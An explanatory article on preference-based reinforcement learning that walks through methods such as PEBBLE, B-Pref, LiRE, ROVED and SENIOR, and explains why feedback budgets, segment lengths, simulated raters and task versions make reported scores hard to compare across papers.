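# Why results in preference-based reinforcement learning are hard to compare between papers

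## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and how are its methods scored?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Somebody normally has to write that reward by hand, which people find the hardest part, and preference-based methods remove the need to do so. Researchers have used them to teach simulated robots to walk and do backflips, and to train programs to play Atari games. The tuning of chatbots on human ratings grew out of the same idea. Papers on control tasks usually report a score for each method they test, but two such scores often come from experiments that differ in more than the method used.

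In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns by interacting with an environment. At every time step it receives an observation of the environment (for a simulated robot, typically the positions and speeds of its joints) and picks an action, such as the forces to apply at those joints. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current work it is a neural network. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. An *episode* is one run of the task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

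What the agent learns therefore depends on the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear exactly how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that maximises the function without doing what its designer wanted. But most people could watch two attempts at the task and pick the better one.

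### The training loop

Learning from comparisons is older than 2017, but the earlier experiments kept to small problems. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks, and later methods have kept the outline of their loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program cuts *segments* out of this record, short clips a fixed number of time steps long, and puts them together in pairs. One pair is a *query*.
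3. A *rater* looks at each pair and says which segment is better, or that they tie. The recorded answer is a *label*.
4. The program fits a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the numbers that the reward model puts out, in place of a reward from the environment.

Then the loop starts again, because the improved agent reaches situations that the existing labels don't cover. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept repeating the same rally.

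In their experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and hired raters took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The program trained three reward models side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this gave worse results than picking pairs at random.

### From labels to a reward

A label records only which segment won, while the agent needs a number at every time step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's output in state $s$ under action $a$. The probability that a rater prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is then

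$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1)\,\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\,\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

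The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the rater preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose each segment is four steps long, and the reward model gives the steps of the first segment rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and those of the second 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. If the rater preferred the first, this pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the rater preferred the second, it adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the fitting step pushes the model's prediction harder towards the second segment. A tie adds the average of these two losses, 0.81.

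The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the segments are of equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of a learned reward. They also determine its scale only loosely. Doubling every reward in the example raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, but if a rater never errs, larger differences keep lowering the loss. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to zero mean and a constant spread, while others restrict it to a fixed range. This means a learned reward of 0.7 can't be compared with a true reward of 0.7, which is one reason papers mostly score the trained agent rather than the reward model's raw values.

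### PEBBLE

On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels to train agents that performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. But their agents needed a lot of experience. Because the reward model keeps changing during training, they had chosen *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from behaviour the current policy has just produced and then discard it. *Off-policy* algorithms store old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, but the buffer also keeps old rewards, which were computed by reward models that have since changed.

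*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) removed the obstacle by recomputing the reward of every step stored in the buffer each time the reward model changes. The paper calls this relabelling, though it changes only the rewards and not the rater's labels.

Their other change concerns the start of training. An untrained robot flails, and a rater who has to choose between two bouts of flailing conveys very little. So PEBBLE begins with a phase of exploration, 10,000 time steps in the original experiments, in which the agent has no task at all and earns a reward for novelty:

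$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states in the buffer. The further the agent gets from where it has already been, the more it earns. Only afterwards do the queries begin, and by then there is some variety to judge.

On a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved the result considerably and that adding exploration improved it further. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the real reward on three locomotion tasks. The 2017 method did not match its own reference agent, although it received as many labels or more. That comparison needs some care because the 2017 method was re-implemented on a newer on-policy algorithm and differed from PEBBLE in the learning algorithm, the exploration phase and the rule for picking queries.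 When Lee and colleagues gave the 2017 method an exploration phase too, it improved on two of the three tasks. The rule for picking queries mattered on the four-legged robot but made no difference on the two easier bodies.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, soon adopted PEBBLE as one of its two reference algorithms. The other was the re-implemented 2017 method.

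### Online and offline

Both of these methods work *online*, meaning the agent gathers new behaviour while it learns and the program draws queries from that behaviour. *Offline* methods learn from a fixed dataset of behaviour recorded from another source. A rater compares segments from the dataset, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons assigns a reward to every recorded step. The agent then trains on the labelled data without acting in the environment. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling platform that supports both modes.

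An offline score depends on the recordings as much as on the method. If the dataset contains only clumsy walking, no query can show the rater a good gait. The word "offline" can also mislead, because Christiano and colleagues used it for a Pong experiment in which labelling stopped early but the agent kept gathering new behaviour.

### The standard experiment

A method meant for tasks without a reward is hard to score. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries, and Lee and colleagues reported a backflip from a similar robot with 50. That is eighteen times fewer queries, but neither team had a numerical measure of backflip quality. Both published videos as evidence, and in both cases the authors did the rating.

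To score a method, researchers use tasks that already have a reward function, the *task reward*, and hide it from the learner. A program that has access to the task reward answers the queries in place of a person. The simplest such program, the *oracle*, adds up the task reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. B-Pref added simulated raters that make errors, skip queries or give more weight to the end of a segment. After training, researchers measure the agent's return under the task reward, usually alongside that of an agent trained directly on the task reward.

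The reasoning is that if all the labels follow from one reward function, a good learner should score well on that function. A program can also answer thousands of queries almost instantly and for free, so a team can repeat each run with several *seeds*, the random starting points of training, and average the results. In the 2017 experiments on robotics tasks, the curves for simulated labels are averages of five runs, while those for human labels come from a single run.

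Even when the reward value is withheld, other parts of a task can reveal information about it to the agent. In the standard versions of several robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about what it should be doing. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these early endings and added a penalty to the task reward instead. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and dropped a penalty on large forces, reasoning that a rater watching a video cannot see forces. These changes are sensible, but they mean that returns on the modified robotics tasks are not directly comparable with returns on the standard versions.

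### Three collections of tasks

Much of the work uses three public collections. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) provides simulated bodies such as a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid. Nearly all rewards are between 0 and 1 per time step and episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. *Meta-World* (2019) has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and papers normally report how often the arm succeeds. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) provides fixed datasets for offline learning, with recordings from hand-designed controllers, human demonstrators and mixtures of policies.

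Reinforcement learning research more broadly still uses all three benchmarks. For example, *V-Simba* (2026) tested on the Control Suite, *METTA* (2026) on Meta-World and *GoldenStart* (2026) on D4RL.

However, two papers that use the same collection may run different tasks or use different task rewards. The *V-Simba* experiments cover 18 tasks from the Control Suite and leave out the easy ones. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) traced undocumented changes in Meta-World, including a complete replacement of its reward functions. On the task of picking up an object and placing it, the old function gave about 1,200 per time step at success and the new one gives 10. They trained the same methods under both sets of rewards. One method, PaCo, succeeded in 26.2 per cent of attempts on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and in 73.6 per cent under the new.

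PaCo learns directly from rewards rather than from preferences. In a preference experiment, a change to the task reward affects both the simulated rater, which bases its answers on that reward, and the reference agent, which trains on it. Lee and colleagues stated that they used the new reward functions and varied the starting and goal positions, which the standard single-task version keeps fixed.

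### What stands behind one number

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues complained that the field had no standard benchmark, and that without consistent evaluation it is hard to tell what a design decision does or to compare such decisions across papers. A published score rests on a long row of them. Somebody chose the task, its version and the reward that goes with it; online or offline learning, and in the second case the dataset; the number of labels and when they arrive; the length of a segment; the rule for picking pairs; the rater; the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training; and finally the number of seeds and the way of boiling them down to one figure. Three papers settled some of these as follows for simulated robots, leaving out the manipulation tasks:

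| Choice | Christiano and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Lee and colleagues, B-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Eight from the OpenAI Gym collection, modified | Three from the Control Suite | Two from the Control Suite |
| Labels from a simulated rater | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Segment length | 15 to 60 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps |
| Rule for picking pairs | Disagreement between reward models | Pairs the model finds hardest to call | Disagreement, in the main comparison |
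| Simulated raters | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle and five imperfect ones |
| Runs per result | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Reported figure | Mean task reward | Mean return | Return relative to a reference agent, averaged over the middle half of the runs |

Largely the same team wrote the papers in the last two columns, PEBBLE and B-Pref, in the same year. Yet even their segment lengths on Meta-World differ, with 10 steps in PEBBLE and 25 in B-Pref.

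## What does a feedback budget count?

A feedback budget is the number of labels a method may use. Papers consider one method more efficient than another if it reaches the same return with fewer labels. Published budgets range from 4 to 30,000 labels, but the same number of labels can require different amounts of human work and provide different amounts of training data.

PEBBLE and B-Pref, both from 2021, became the model for later work, and three methods from 2022 became the usual baselines. SURF produces extra labels from unlabelled behaviour. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for reaching states where several reward models disagree. Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the agent's estimates of future reward fit the labels. A later method, QPA, draws its queries from the agent's most recent behaviour.

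Newer papers compare their methods with these. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) picks clips in which a robot arm visibly moves, while *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three agents side by side so that the clips differ. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, which sends most queries to a model that matches images with text. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. For offline learning, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, which sorts clips into ranked lists.

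Their experiments used the following settings. A session is one round of queries between two stretches of training. A dash means the paper's main text gives no number.

| Paper | Tasks | Labels | Labels per session | Segment length | Environment steps | Rater | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 50 | – | Oracle and five imperfect ones | 10 |
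| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 or 20,000 | 50 or 100 | 25 | – | Oracle and five imperfect ones | 10 |
| Driss and colleagues | Walker-walk | 100 | 10 | 50 | 500,000 | Oracle, and one that guesses on close pairs | 10 |
| Driss and colleagues | Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500,000 | Oracle, and one that guesses on close pairs | 10 |
| Driss and colleagues | Two navigation tasks | 4 to 20 | 2 to 4 | 20 to 50 | 20,000 or 80,000 | Simulated | 5 |
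| Ni and colleagues | Door Open, Door Unlock | 1,000 | 10 or 20 | 50 | 1,000,000 | Oracle | 5 |
| Ni and colleagues | Door Lock, Handle Press, Window Open, Window Close | 250 | 5 or 10 | 50 | 1,000,000 | Oracle | 5 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Eight Meta-World tasks, among them door-open and button-press | Set task by task | 250 at the start, then up to 32 | 50 | – | Image-text model, with a trusted rater for doubtful pairs | 5 |
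| Nabail and colleagues | Ten Meta-World tasks, among them Door Open | Set task by task | – | – | 1,000,000 | Oracle | 5 to 15 |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight Meta-World tasks, offline | 500 or 1,000 | 100 per ranked list | 25 | None | Simulated, may call ties | 6 |

On Walker-walk, Driss and colleagues allowed 100 labels and Lee and colleagues allowed 500 to 2,000. Budgets for the robot arm in Meta-World differ even more. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 or 20,000 labels to teach it to press a button, and Ni and colleagues used 250 to teach it to close a window. Driss and colleagues left Meta-World out because its tasks often need 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which they consider unrealistic to ask of people.

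Researchers also choose these budgets in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 labels and looked for the smallest one that raised its success rate above 50 per cent on each task. Nabail and colleagues used budgets common in earlier papers. A budget may therefore reflect what an older method needed or what earlier papers used, but neither is an estimate of how many questions a person would be willing to answer.

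### The length of a clip

A label compares only the total rewards of two segments. If each segment has 50 steps, the label relates 100 unknown reward values without determining any of them. Suppose a robot arm spends 40 steps reaching for a button and 10 steps pressing it, and the rater prefers this clip to one in which the arm only reaches. The label raises the predicted total for all 50 steps, but the reward model needs other labels to learn that the last 10 mattered.

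Shorter clips locate the reward more precisely but give the rater less information. A tenth of a stride, for example, looks much the same in a good walk and a bad one. RL-VLM-F, which uses a large vision-language model as the rater, compares single time steps, the shortest possible clips. Ghosh and colleagues note that it needs more queries than PEBBLE for this reason, and they ran it with a budget of 20,000. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show how many comparisons of short clips are worth one comparison of long clips.

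One can at least count the time steps the rater sees. With two 50-step segments per label, 1,000 labels cover up to 100,000 time steps. With the 10-step segments PEBBLE used on Meta-World, the same number of labels covers 20,000. The 20,000 labels in B-Pref cover up to a million steps. The 100 labels Driss and colleagues allowed on Walker-walk cover at most 10,000, or 2 per cent of the half million training steps.

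### From answers to training pairs

In the usual procedure every answer becomes one training example for the reward model. LiRE gets more out of each answer by sorting. Choi and colleagues build a ranked list in this way:

1. The program puts one randomly chosen segment into an empty list.
2. It draws a new segment and asks the rater to compare it with a segment in the middle of the list.
3. If the rater prefers the new segment, the search continues in the upper half. If the rater prefers the old one, it continues in the lower half. If they tie, the new segment joins the old one's group and the search ends.
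4. When the program has found the right place, it draws the next segment.

This is binary insertion, a standard way of sorting. The $k$-th segment needs at most $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ answers to find its place, so a list of 100 segments needs at most

$$\sum_{k=2}^{100} \lceil \log_2 k \rceil = 573$$

answers. But once the list exists, the program knows the order of any two segments in it, and 100 segments form $\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950$ pairs. The reward model can train on all of them. With independently chosen pairs, 573 answers would have given 573 training pairs.

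The lists in the experiments were shorter, because Choi and colleagues started a new one after every 100 answers. Many searches ended early in ties, and the lists ended up with about nine groups each. On average each answer produced 11.3 training pairs, so a budget of 500 labels meant roughly 5,700 training pairs. Those pairs cover less varied behavior, because each answer adds about 0.47 new segments, compared with two when every query is a fresh pair.

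Choi and colleagues argue that the extra pairs, although they follow logically from the answers, teach the reward model how strong a preference is. If a segment beats one neighbour in the list and also everything below that neighbour, the model has to spread the rewards out accordingly. To test this, they kept the total at 500 answers and changed only the number of answers per list. On a task in which the arm presses a button from above, success was 36.9 per cent with independent pairs, 67.2 per cent with five lists and 77.7 per cent with a single list. On a task with a lever, the corresponding figures were 70.2, 95.7 and 99.3 per cent. The results on the button task varied a good deal between the six runs, but success rose with longer lists on both tasks.

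LiRE has a second advantage in the comparison with other methods, because it replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward sum itself. This stretches the differences between good segments. On a task in which the arm closes a box, with a budget of 500 labels in every case, ordinary training succeeded in 10.3 per cent of attempts, the new formula alone in 11.3 per cent, the lists alone in 22.7 per cent, and both together in 51.5 per cent.

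Sorting assumes that answers are consistent. A rater who calls small differences a tie breaks that assumption, even without making mistakes. For example, if three segments have summed rewards of 100, 110 and 120, and the rater ignores differences below 12.5, the threshold in the main experiments, then the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first doesn't tie with the third. Depending on the order in which they arrive, all three may end up in one group, which teaches the reward model a tie that the rater would not have given. Mistakes can spread in the same way. Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the answers at random and found that LiRE lost less than training on independent pairs did, so on their tasks the benefit of sorting outweighed the harm from spreading mistakes.

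SeqRank, which compares each new segment with one it has already collected, got about 2.2 training pairs per answer in the same experiments, fewer than LiRE. With 500 answers and the new formula, SeqRank succeeded in 61.8 per cent of attempts, averaged over the Meta-World tasks, and LiRE in 74.8 per cent. QPA cuts shorter snippets out of labelled segments. Ni and colleagues ran it with snippets of 35 to 45 steps and an augmentation ratio of 20, so one answer can supply many slightly different training pairs.

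### Answers that never become labels

A label count can also understate human effort. An experimenter may show each pair to several people and record the majority's choice. If five people judge each of 1,000 pairs, the paper can correctly report 1,000 labels, though they took 5,000 judgements to collect. These labels are presumably better than a single rater's, so a budget of 1,000 majority labels is not equivalent to one of 1,000 single judgements.

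Raters may also decline to answer. One of the simulated raters in B-Pref skips a query if neither segment contains enough of the desired behaviour. In the published procedure, each session has a fixed number of queries and the program doesn't replace skipped ones, so they use up budget without producing a label. If a paper counted only recorded labels, the same rater's skips wouldn't use any budget. The difference could matter, because Lee and colleagues found that on the four-legged robot, agents learned better from the rater that skips than from the oracle that answers every query.

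### Help from outside the budget

ROVED shows that the number of labels in a feedback budget can differ greatly from the number used in training. Its reward model trains on 30,000 labelled pairs, but only some of the labels come from the *oracle*, Ghosh and colleagues' term for any trusted and expensive rater, whether a person or a large vision-language model. A smaller model supplies the rest. It scores each camera image by its similarity to a written description of the task, such as "open the door", adds up the scores over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total.

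These labels are often wrong, so the program compares each one with the reward model's prediction. If the two roughly agree, the label goes into training. If the reward model gives the preferred segment less than one chance in a thousand, the program treats the label as wrong and flips it. Pairs in between are candidates for the oracle, which labels at most 32 of them per session. The program also uses the oracle's labels to improve the image-text model.

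Ghosh and colleagues report that ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle queries on most tasks, and with 63.5 per cent fewer on the button task, 66.6 per cent fewer on sweeping and 80 per cent fewer on drawer opening. This is a fair comparison of oracle queries, but it doesn't show that ROVED learns from less data, since its reward model still had 30,000 pairs. ROVED also had a pre-trained model and a sentence describing the goal, neither of which PEBBLE receives. In a further test, they reused an image-text model that oracle labels from a related task had already improved, and they report up to 90 per cent fewer queries, 2,500 instead of 25,000. Counting queries for the second task alone leaves out the labels that improved the model on the first.

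The same question applies to SURF's machine-made labels and to every method that explores before the first query. PEBBLE's exploration phase uses experience but no labels. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 10,000 steps of exploration and the re-implemented 2017 method 32,000. Ni and colleagues used 9,000 steps and Ghosh and colleagues 6,000, counting an initial stretch of random actions. B-Pref's reference agents, which learn from the task reward, also had an exploration phase, so it does not favour either them or the preference-based agents.

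Computation is another resource that label counts leave out. PB2 trains three agents on the labels that QPA would use for one. UBP2 learns to predict the results of its actions and searches through imagined futures before each move, favouring those with high predicted reward and those its models are unsure about. On ten Meta-World tasks, it succeeded in 76.1 per cent of attempts, averaged over the course of training, compared with 60.8 per cent for RUNE and 61.6 per cent for Meta-Reward-Net. A version of UBP2 that plans without using uncertainty reached 62.6 per cent. Planning alone therefore added little, and most of the gain came from where the agent went and which pairs it asked about.

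In UBP2, the size of the budget also affects how long the agent plans. The agent plans only while it has labels left to request, then switches to a faster policy that acts without planning. If sessions stay the same size, doubling the budget doubles the time the agent spends planning. A better score at the larger budget can therefore come from the extra labels or the extra planning.

### Which pairs, and when

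A label is more useful if the reward model could not have predicted it. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which pairs to label, using PEBBLE on the four-legged robot with 1,000 and 2,000 queries. One rule picked pairs at random. Two picked the most uncertain pairs, measured either by how much several reward models disagreed or by how close the predicted preference was to even. Another picked pairs that were as different from one another as possible, and two mixed rules first selected uncertain pairs and then chose a varied set from among them.

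The two uncertainty rules gave the best returns. Choosing for variety did no better than choosing at random and slowed the program down. When the rater could call ties, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, so the number of answers other than ties is a poor measure of how useful a batch of labels is. This test covers only one learning method and one body, and on easier bodies the choice of rule had made no difference to PEBBLE.

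A rule for choosing which pairs to label can work in one method and fail in another. Nabail and colleagues tested a version of UBP2 that chose the pairs whose labels were hardest to predict. On the door-opening task, its success rate averaged 0.1 per cent over training, compared with 70.7 per cent in the main experiment, where UBP2 favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Yet in Ni and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE also chose the hardest pairs and ended at 60 per cent on the door task with 1,000 labels. The two papers average their results differently, but that can't explain a gap this large.

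Ni and colleagues designed SENIOR to choose pairs that a person can judge easily. It keeps the 30 per cent of candidate pairs in which the arm's hand moves around most, then selects from those the pairs in which the hand moves in different directions in the two clips. They argue that people make mistakes when little happens or when both clips look alike. This is plausible, but their main experiments can't test it, because the labels come from an oracle, which doesn't make such mistakes. Any gain from the rule in those experiments came from showing the reward model more useful behaviour.

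The timing of labels seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. The number of queries per session stayed constant in the first, started at twice that number and fell in the second, and started at half that number and rose in the third. On most tasks, they found that neither alternative was much better than the constant schedule.

Papers also differ in when the last label arrives. On Walker-walk in B-Pref, the agent had ten feedback sessions, one every 20,000 steps, whatever the budget. A larger budget made each session bigger, and the labels ran out after about 200,000 steps. Ni and colleagues held a session every 5,000 steps and allowed 1,000 labels on each of their two hardest door tasks, with 10 queries per session for opening the door and 20 for unlocking it. The labels therefore lasted for half of the million training steps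 on the opening task and a quarter on the unlocking task.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Most comparisons in these papers use a single budget for each task. Ni and colleagues also varied the budget on two tasks, locking a door and opening a window, with 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels. The version of SENIOR built on Meta-Reward-Net had the highest success rate at every budget. It succeeded almost every time on the door task with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more to do as well. Ni and colleagues conclude from this that SENIOR is at least four times as efficient with feedback.

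The factor of four depends on the chosen target. It compares the budgets at which two methods reach nearly 100 per cent on one task, and it can only be a ratio of two of the four budgets the experiment tried. The same data show a wide gap between methods at 250 labels, but by 1,000 a rival has almost closed it. A paper that tested only the larger budget would have reported that the methods perform about equally well.

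SENIOR's success rose with every increase in the budget, while that of other methods sometimes fell. If one method improves as another gets worse, their ranking may reverse. Ni and colleagues attribute the drops to noisy feedback from badly chosen pairs. If noise means wrong answers, it can't explain them, because the oracle in this experiment never errs. Uninformative pairs could have caused the drops, and so could chance, since each result rests on five runs.

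Driss and colleagues published numbers in which the order does change. In their navigation task, an agent crosses an open square, and the return is the negative of its distance from the goal added up over time, so values closer to zero are better. In PointMaze it has to find its way through a maze, and higher is better. The figures are means over five runs, with one standard deviation:

| Method | Navigation, 4 labels | Navigation, 10 labels | PointMaze, 8 labels | PointMaze, 20 labels |
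|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB2 | −211 ± 59 | −127 ± 19 | 19 ± 4 | 146 ± 29 |
| QPA | −406 ± 165 | −112 ± 24 | 31 ± 37 | 111 ± 14 |
| PEBBLE | −324 ± 66 | −165 ± 71 | 33 ± 31 | 98 ± 53 |
| RUNE | −360 ± 79 | −147 ± 63 | 36 ± 36 | 90 ± 50 |

QPA is last in the open square with 4 labels and first with 10. In the maze, PB2 goes from last to first and RUNE from first to last. Driss and colleagues report an advantage of 20 to 30 per cent over QPA at most PointMaze budgets of 12 labels or more. Their advantage at 4 labels in the open square is large, and PB2's lead at 20 labels in the maze also looks reliable. The order at 8 labels is much less certain because the other three methods have standard deviations about as large as their means, and five runs are too few to distinguish a mean of 31 from one of 36.

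The problem persists with larger budgets. Choi and colleagues compared OPRL, an offline method that asks about pairs on which its reward models disagree, with a plain reward model that receives random pairs. On a sweeping task with 500 labels, OPRL scored 94.1 per cent and the plain model 79.8 per cent. With 1,000 labels, OPRL fell to 85.5 per cent while the plain model rose to 90.8 per cent. OPRL's lower score with twice as many labels again suggests that chance affects the results.

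The length of training can change how methods rank even when the number of labels stays the same. On the handle task, Ni and colleagues allowed 250 labels, which their agents had used up after about 125,000 steps. At 500,000 steps, a combination of RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts and QPA in 56 per cent. At a million steps, the combination was still at 76 per cent, but QPA had reached 80 per cent.

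### What a budget costs in hours

A label count is easier to judge when converted to working time. The middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported for their hired raters is four seconds per query. At that rate, the 100 labels that Driss and colleagues allowed on Walker-walk take just under seven minutes, and 1,000 labels take a little over an hour. The 20,000 labels for the button-pressing task in B-Pref take about 22 hours if the raters take no breaks and don't slow down.

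That is for training one agent. Lee and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and an online experiment needs new labels for each run because each agent behaves differently and so produces different clips. To get a single averaged result at that budget, a human rater would have to watch a robot arm for 222 hours, or five and a half weeks of full-time work.

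## What does a simulated rater do, and does it do the same in every paper?

Human labels take a long time to collect, so most published scores are based on answers from a program, usually the oracle. Real people hesitate, lose attention and press the wrong button. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues therefore wrote SimTeacher, a simulated rater with settings that imitate several of these weaknesses. Later papers use the same names for their raters, but raters with the same name can follow different rules in different papers.

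### How SimTeacher answers a query

SimTeacher receives two segments and knows the task reward $r$ at every step of both. It has five settings: a skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, a tie threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, a rationality constant $\beta$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a mistake probability $\epsilon$. It works through four steps in a fixed order:

1. It adds up the task reward over each segment. If the larger sum is below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query, because neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.
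2. Otherwise, if the two sums differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference at random, with a probability that favours the better segment.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it records the opposite of what it has just drawn.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big)}$$

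where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the true reward in place of the learned one and two extra settings. If $\beta$ is zero, the choice is a coin flip, and as $\beta$ grows the better segment wins almost every time. A $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the weight of earlier steps. The last step counts in full, the one before it counts $\gamma$ times as much, the one before that $\gamma^2$ times, and so on.

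The order of the steps matters when settings are combined. Ties and skips leave the procedure before step 4, so SimTeacher never introduces random errors into them. By contrast, when Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with noisy labels, they corrupted the ties as well. At a noise level of 10 per cent, each tie had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a preference for the first segment and a 5 per cent chance of becoming a preference for the second.

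As printed, the procedure also assumes that rewards aren't negative. The oracle's skip threshold is zero, so if every reward is negative, both sums fall below the threshold and step 1 discards every query. This doesn't affect B-Pref's own tasks. But on the open-square task that Driss and colleagues used for PB2, where the reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, the printed oracle would never produce a label.

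### The six standard raters

Lee and colleagues defined six raters by changing one setting of the oracle at a time:

| Rater | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0 | Picks the higher sum |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however clear the pair |
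| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Discards pairs in which both clips score low |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect. The program also lets researchers combine several weaknesses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of these raters matches a real person.

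Even the oracle has two definitions, which differ when the two segments' reward sums are exactly equal. Under the written definition, the oracle prefers the second segment, whereas SimTeacher's formula gives each segment a probability of one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. Such ties are rare if the reward changes a little with every movement, as it does in B-Pref. But on a task that gives reward only at success, most early pairs would tie at zero.

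Myopic's errors are systematic, unlike those of Stoc and Mistake. For example, a walker might earn 1 per step for 40 steps and 0.5 per step for the last 10 in one clip, a total of 45. In a second clip, it earns 0.5 per step for 40 steps and 1 per step for the last 10, a total of 30. The oracle prefers the first clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight. The weighted totals are then 6.7 and 8.2, so Myopic prefers the second clip every time.

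This rater is more short-sighted when segments are longer. With the same setting, the first step has less than 1 per cent of the last step's weight in a 50-step segment, but would have 39 per cent in the 10-step segments that PEBBLE used on Meta-World.

### What happened to the two reference algorithms

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the re-implemented 2017 method with all six raters. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, which can give wrong labels. PEBBLE did better than the 2017 method in most settings, by the widest margin on the robot arm.

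Label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels, treats a recorded preference as 95 per cent certain instead of 100. It helped PEBBLE little on Walker-walk with 500 labels from Mistake, a simulated rater that gets 10 per cent of its labels wrong. The smoothing assumes that 5 per cent are wrong, so a better-matched correction might have helped more.

On the four-legged robot, both Equal and Skip led to higher returns than the oracle. Equal probably did so because the oracle has to choose a clip even when the two reward sums are 30.0 and 30.1. The loss function then trains the reward model to score the clips as if one were clearly better, while a tie label trains it to score them about the same.

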